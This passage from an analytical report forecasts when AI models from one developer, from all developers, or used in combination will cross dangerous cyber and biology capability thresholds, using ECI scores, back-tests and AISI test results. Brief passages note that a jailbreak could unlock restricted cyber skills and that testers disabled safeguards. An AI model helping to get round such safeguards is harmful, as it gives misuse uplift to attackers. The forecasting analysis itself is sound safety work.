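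In May 2026, AISI couldn't tell whether the two April models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. By December it saw "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Astra's results make a pause look unlikely, but there is too little evidence to tell a lasting lead from a permanently faster trend.

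The forecast can directly include the chance of another jump. In the earlier example, the chance of crossing the uncertain threshold within six months was 43%. A jump worth seven months of progress would add about eight points to the series and raise that chance to 88%. If the forecaster gives such a jump a 25% chance of happening in those six months, the combined probability is about 55%. The 25% is a judgement based on roughly two jumps in three years, one from reasoning models in late 2024 and one from the models of April 2026.

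### A back-test on the general index

In a back-test, a forecaster uses only the earlier data to make a forecast, then compares it with the later data. Few back-tests of the best score across developers have been published, but the ECI records are enough for a simple one.

| Records used | Points gained per year | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 129.8 for December 2024 | 142.7 (o1) |
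| March 2023 to August 2025 | 12.4 | 158.5 for June 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.1 | 162.1 for June 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

The first line would not have reached o1's score until 2030, but OpenAI released o1 six months after the last record in the fit. Ten months ahead, the line that began in September 2024 was within half a point of the actual best score. The line that included older records was four points too low, or about three and a half months of progress.

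The best result benefits from hindsight because it starts just when reasoning models changed the trend. In August 2025, a forecaster had less reason to be sure that the new pace would last. All the scores also come from the September 2026 data, which include tests that did not exist when the forecasts would have been made. The back-test supports extending a straight line for up to a year within one period of development, but forecasts that cross a break in the trend can be wrong by years.

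### Forecasts for people without restricted access

A forecaster can estimate what someone limited to open-weight models will be able to reach by extending the series of the best open-weight models. Alternatively, the forecaster can estimate when any model will first cross a capability threshold, then add the lag before an open-weight model does.

Suppose the best closed model scores 162, the best open-weight model scores 154, and the threshold is exactly 170. The open-weight series is 16 points below the threshold and, at 14 points a year, crosses it after 13.7 months. With the same uncertainties as before, the chance that it crosses within a year is 33%.

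In the lag forecast, the closed frontier has eight more points to gain and crosses the threshold after 6.9 months, with a standard deviation of about three months. Adding a lag of six months, with a standard deviation of two, gives 12.9 months. If the two errors are independent, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 months. The 90% interval is then 7 to 19 months, and the chance of crossing within a year is 40%. But the errors may partly cancel, because an unusually early leap by a closed model is likely to take longer to match.

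The two forecasts nearly agree because the example uses the same rate of progress for both series. The recent rate of open-weight progress is harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's May data, a line from DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) to Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) rises 14 points a year. Starting instead from the May 2025 version of R1 gives 10.5 points a year. At that rate, the open-weight series crosses after 18 months, and the chance of crossing within a year falls to 12%. Forecasts that use only the open-weight series are this sensitive because it has few record-setters and one strong release can change its slope.

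The lag forecast responds sooner to jumps at the frontier. Mythos Preview was released in April 2026. Adding the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in July gives a forecast that an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November. GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, and the model matched Mythos Preview on browser exploits.

The same forecast did less well on complete attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and CAISI, published on 23 July, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview on the Cyber-ECI. A forecast based on the lag in one skill can therefore give too early a date for a threshold that requires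 several skills.

The forecasts diverge more if companies change their release policies. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, both methods would keep predicting progress that downloaders couldn't use. Allowing for a 25% chance that no developer publishes a suitable model lowers the lag forecast from 40% to 30%.

If closed developers keep their best models restricted, the overall frontier can keep rising while an ordinary subscriber's best capability stays flat. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra, the more skilled model, refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a past release delay to the date the frontier crosses a capability threshold would give too early a forecast for subscribers. A separate series for subscribers, scored with safeguards on, would show the difference, but it would not account for a new jailbreak, which could give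 them the restricted skill in a single day.

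## Crossing dates for one developer, all developers and combined models

Forecasting the best score across all developers takes more work than following one company, and is worthwhile only if the two forecasts give different dates. A forecaster can estimate the difference in advance and check the estimate against past releases.

### The order of the dates

If several developers are approaching the same dangerous capability threshold, the field crosses it when the first of them does:

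field's crossing date = the earliest of the developers' crossing dates

Allowing people to combine models can bring the date forward again and can't delay it, because anyone with several models can still give the whole job to one of them. For someone who can use all the models, the dates fall in this order:

combined models ≤ best single model from any developer ≤ best model from one named developer

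The order of the crossing dates may not hold for someone who can't use all the models, such as a member of the public when the named developer crosses the threshold first but restricts access to its model.

### How much earlier the first crossing comes

Suppose a forecaster expects each of three developers to cross a threshold in December 2027, with a standard deviation of six months. If the three dates are independent and normally distributed, at least one developer is likely to cross before December. On average, the earliest of the three dates falls 0.85 standard deviations, or about five months, before the mean, so the expected first crossing is in July 2027.

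Real developers' dates are correlated. Companies buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so a breakthrough at one tends to bring the others' dates forward too. A correlation of 0.75 means that three-quarters of the variance in each date comes from causes shared by all the developers. Those causes make the whole group early or late, so only the remaining quarter separates the first developer from the rest. The standard deviation of that part is 6 × √0.25, or three months. The expected first crossing is then 0.85 × 3 months early, which is about two and a half months.

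| Developers with the same expected date | Months earlier, if independent | Months earlier, if correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

Going from three developers to ten less than doubles the effect, even if all ten are equally close to the threshold. In practice few are, and a developer a year behind the others adds almost nothing.

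Averages understate the chance of an early crossing, which matters to a security team that needs early warning. One developer has a 16% chance of crossing at least six months ahead of its expected date. The chance that at least one of the three does so is about 27% if their dates have a correlation of 0.75, and 40% if the dates are independent. An accurate forecast for one developer can therefore be far too low as an estimate of the chance that any developer crosses early.

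### Dates for combined models

A job with several parts gives each developer several dates, one for each part. In this hypothetical example, two developers' models become good enough at the two halves of a cyberattack at different times in the same year:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Earlier of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | January | August | January |
| Exploiting flaws | September | February | February |
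| Both | September | August | February |

A's models can first do the whole job in September and B's in August, so the best single model crosses the threshold in August. Someone who uses A's model to find flaws and B's to exploit them can do it in February, six months earlier. An analyst who followed only A would have dated the crossing to September, seven months late.

The crossing date for a single model is the earliest date by which any one developer has crossed the threshold on every subtask. For combined models, it is the date by which every subtask has been crossed by at least one developer. In general, the combined-model date is never later than the single-model date. This rule has the same structure as the inequality for scores on the weakest subtask.

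The gain depends on the developers reaching different capabilities first. If B had reached finding in February and exploiting in August, the combination would have crossed in August, the same month as B alone. Losses when work passes between the models would also delay the February date.

The two open-weight models that led in cyber skills in summer 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, did not complement each other in this way. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 both at writing exploits (32% to 24%) and at the simulated attack "The Last Ones". Someone limited to open-weight models would have gained little from adding GLM-5.2 except lower costs. These two tests don't rule out GLM-5.2 being better at some narrower skill.

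Combining models also doesn't bring the crossing date forward if every model fails at the same subtask. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and place the main barriers in the physical ones, which require materials and practical skill. If no model can get a novice past one of those stages, adding another company's model to improve the planning doesn't change the crossing date. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already weakening these barriers, so the protection may be temporary.

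### When each developer passed each score

The table shows when each developer first released a model that reached each of six round scores on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 data. A dash means that none of the developer's models had reached that score by early August.

| ECI score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | First Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 12 Sep 2024 | 24 Feb 2025 | 11 Dec 2024 | 9 Apr 2025 | DeepSeek, 20 Jan 2025 |
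| 140 | 17 Dec 2024 | 24 Feb 2025 | 31 Mar 2025 | 24 Jun 2025 | DeepSeek, 28 May 2025 |
| 145 | 16 Apr 2025 | 29 Sep 2025 | 5 Jun 2025 | 9 Jul 2025 | Moonshot, 6 Nov 2025 |
| 150 | 7 Aug 2025 | 5 Feb 2026 | 18 Nov 2025 | 17 Feb 2026 | Z.ai, 7 Apr 2026 |
| 155 | 11 Dec 2025 | 16 Apr 2026 | – | – | Moonshot, 16 Jul 2026 |
| 160 | 23 Apr 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 | – | – | – |

OpenAI was the first developer to reach each of the six scores, so its dates are also the field's. A perfect forecast of Anthropic's releases would have been late for the field by four months on average, and by six months at a score of 150. A perfect forecast of Google's releases would have been late by about three months on average at the four scores Google reached. That average understates Google's lag because it leaves out the two scores Google had not yet reached. Counting those two gaps at their length in early August raises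 the average to almost four months.

These dates allow a rough check of the arithmetic for three developers. At the four scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reached, the first crossing came two and a half months before the average of their three dates. The arithmetic gives the same gap for a standard deviation of six months and a correlation of 0.75. It also gives that gap for a standard deviation of three months and no correlation, so the match doesn't confirm either pair of values. OpenAI crossed first every time, so part of the gap is a standing lead rather than luck.

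Some crossing dates depend on tiny differences in score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97. With 0.03 points more, Anthropic would have reached 150 in November 2025 instead of February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, and the missing 0.02 points delayed Anthropic's date for 155 by ten weeks. The uncertainty in each model's score is about a hundred times larger than these shortfalls.

The date when the field first reaches 155 also changes when Epoch AI re-estimates the scores, even though the models stay the same. In the May and June 2026 editions, GPT-5.2 Pro fell just short of 155, and the first models to reach it were GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI and Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Google followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the September edition, GPT-5.2 Pro scored above 155, so the field's date moved to 11 December 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 154.6,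 which left Google without a date.

Averaging over many thresholds makes the comparison less fragile. Of the 36 whole-number scores from 127 to 162, OpenAI reached 28 first, Google five and Anthropic three. On average, Anthropic reached these scores 2.8 months after the field. That is a better estimate of its delay than the four months from the six round scores, which include both near misses.

### The same comparison in biology

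Developers can rank in a similar order on a test closer to a dangerous skill. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures practical virology knowledge, such as how to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Anterola and colleagues collected approximate scores for several models and put the average for human experts at about 22%.

| Model | Released | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 30% |
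| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% |

Every model in the table scored above the experts' average, so the field had crossed that threshold by August 2024 at the latest. The field crossed 40% in August 2025, and Anthropic crossed it six months later, in February 2026. The scores are rounded and Opus 4.5 was only two points short of 40%, so the true delay could easily be three months.

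The companies' decisions came in a different order from the scores. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that threshold. By August, OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High in biology, also as a precaution. Anterola and colleagues consider the two levels comparable. When a company will declare a crossing depends partly on how cautious it is, so a forecast of that date is partly a forecast of caution, and the most cautious developer may declare first with a weaker model.

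Some measures have no crossing date for all developers because only one developer uses them. Anthropic runs trials in which experts plan a biological project with and without a model's help, and it treats a doubling of their scores as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. No other developer has published such a trial, so it is unknown whether another company's model would have doubled the scores in 2025. The small samples also leave it unclear whether any of these differences are real.

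### Who could finish "The Last Ones"

A simulated attack that a model either completes or fails gives a more concrete crossing date. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a useful case because, according to Anterola and colleagues, evaluators can independently verify a complete run.

When UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four publicly available closed models had already completed the attack, the best of them far more reliably than Kimi K3. But the institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which are on in the versions on sale. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

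The crossing date therefore depends on what kind of access a person has:

- Testers who could use the leading closed models without safeguards crossed first, at some point before 23 July.
- Ordinary subscribers may have had no closed American model that would carry out the attack. If so, their date was 16 July, when Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service.
- People who rely on downloads crossed on 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights.

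If the filters on closed models worked, a forecast based only on American companies would have left out the developer that set the public's crossing date. Someone with a working jailbreak would have reached the threshold earlier by using one of the four closed models.

These dates use the loosest possible criterion, a single success in ten attempts, so they depend partly on how many attempts the testers make. Under a stricter criterion of at least five successes in ten, the best closed models had crossed by July but Kimi K3 had not. Forecasters need to choose the criterion before the results appear.

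Kimi K3 was also well behind the most capable closed models in other tests. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's code engine, it never gained full control of the target, while those closed models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. People who could only download models would still have been unable to meet a threshold that required both the network attack and reliable exploits.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

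Whether to compare a model with its own company's earlier models or with everyone's also affects thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have one. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, which a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress as the yearly gain in ECI points between two "frontier" models:

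rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between their releases

They use the word "frontier" in two senses. To measure the industry-wide trend, they count a model as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from any developer. To judge a company's latest model, they require it to beat only that company's earlier models. Their main method uses the company's own models for both the trend and the latest gain, and they offer the industry-wide trend as an alternative.

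They applied the company-based version to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of about 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times Anthropic's trend between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about 16 points a year. Measured from Opus 4.6, which scored 152, the rate was 3.3 times the trend, but over only 61 days. Both ratios are well below five.

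Using the industry-wide trend as the baseline would hardly change this. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 15.5 points over the same year, and the best score across all developers rose by about 16. The jump itself is harder to compare with other developers' models, because Mythos Preview has a score only on Anthropic's own version of the index.

Claude Fable 5 has a public score, and with it the choice makes a visible difference. The table compares it with the most recent frontier model at least three months older, under each meaning:

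| Earlier frontier model | Points gained | Days between releases | Points per year | Multiple of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own (Opus 4.6) | 7.5 | 124 | 22 | 1.4 |
| Any developer's (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 3.9 | 96 | 15 | 0.9 |

Anthropic's own series sped up while the field's did not, because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. The company-based meaning suits a threshold about research automation, where the concern is whether a company's AI is speeding up that company's work. It would mislead a forecaster of misuse, because even a large gain of ten points on a developer's own series adds nothing to the best available capability unless that developer overtakes the leader.

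### How questions name the model

Some forecasts have covered one developer and others have covered many. OpenAI's cyber forecast from the end of 2025 covered only its own models, while the RAND question about Chatbot Arena covered every developer in mainland China. AISI's failed prediction about its Zero Energy network covered all developers. Broad wording targets the right date, but it doesn't make forecasters better at predicting that date.

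The difference in wording can be worth months. With the September data, five questions about the same ECI score of 155 have five different answers:

| When will a model that scores 155 … | Answer |
|---|---|
| come from any developer? | 11 December 2025 |
| come from Anthropic? | 16 April 2026 |
| come from a Chinese developer? | 16 July 2026 |
| be available to download? | 27 July 2026 |
| come from Google? | after early August 2026 |

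People who repeat a forecast often leave out which question it answers. "AI will reach 155 in April" is a correct summary of a perfect forecast about Anthropic, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that nobody will get there sooner.

Editions of Epoch AI's ECI give different dates for when the field reached 155, so a question based on the index needs to specify which edition will settle it. A clear version might be "On what date will any developer first offer the general public a model that scores at least 170, according to the edition of the ECI current at the end of 2027?" A question about a dangerous skill should also specify whether the safeguards are on, how many attempts the model gets, and whether the answer may combine several models.

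Few forecasting questions allow combinations of models, because a single model's test score is easy to look up but nobody publishes a standard score for the best combination. A question writer can get around this by fixing the subtasks and the passing score for each in advance. The threshold is crossed once every subtask has an accessible model that scores above its passing score. This method ignores losses when work passes between models, so it gives the earliest plausible date.

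### A forecast for a steady leader

One argument for single-company forecasts is that they give nearly the same dates as forecasts for the whole field if the forecaster follows the leading company. OpenAI was first to 28 of the 36 whole-number scores and was usually only weeks behind on the other eight. A perfect forecast of OpenAI's dates would have been late for the field by an average of eight days, if we treat OpenAI, which had not yet reached 162, as having done so in early August. A single company's results are also easier to compare with each other, because the same people often run the same tests in the same harness.

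The arithmetic supports this reply. The table shows how much earlier than the leader the first of two developers crosses on average, if both dates have a standard deviation of six months:

| Leader's expected head start | Months lost, if independent | Months lost, if correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 12 months | 0.3 | less than 0.1 |

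OpenAI reached the six round scores an average of 2.7 months before the next developer. With correlated dates and a lead of about that size, a forecast that tracks only the leader is off by less than three weeks. Eight of the 17 changes at the top of the ECI were from one OpenAI model to another, so frequent changes don't necessarily mean that the field has no steady leader.

It is hard to know in advance which developer will lead steadily. In late June 2024 the best model on the index was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A forecaster who followed only Anthropic from then on would have been three months late on average at the 32 scores from 131 to 162. OpenAI looks like the obvious choice in 2026 partly because forecasters now know how the past two years turned out.

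A developer that leads in general ability may also trail in the skill being forecast. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later. Someone who tracked only OpenAI to forecast exploit skills would have missed the larger jump.

The reply is weakest for people who can use only open-weight models, because they can't use OpenAI's best models and no developer has kept the lead among the models they can use. DeepSeek was the first Chinese developer to reach 135 and 140, which made it the natural company to follow in mid-2025. Moonshot then reached 145 less than a month before DeepSeek, and Z.ai reached 150 almost four months before DeepSeek. Moonshot reached 155 in July 2026, and DeepSeek had not reached it by early August.
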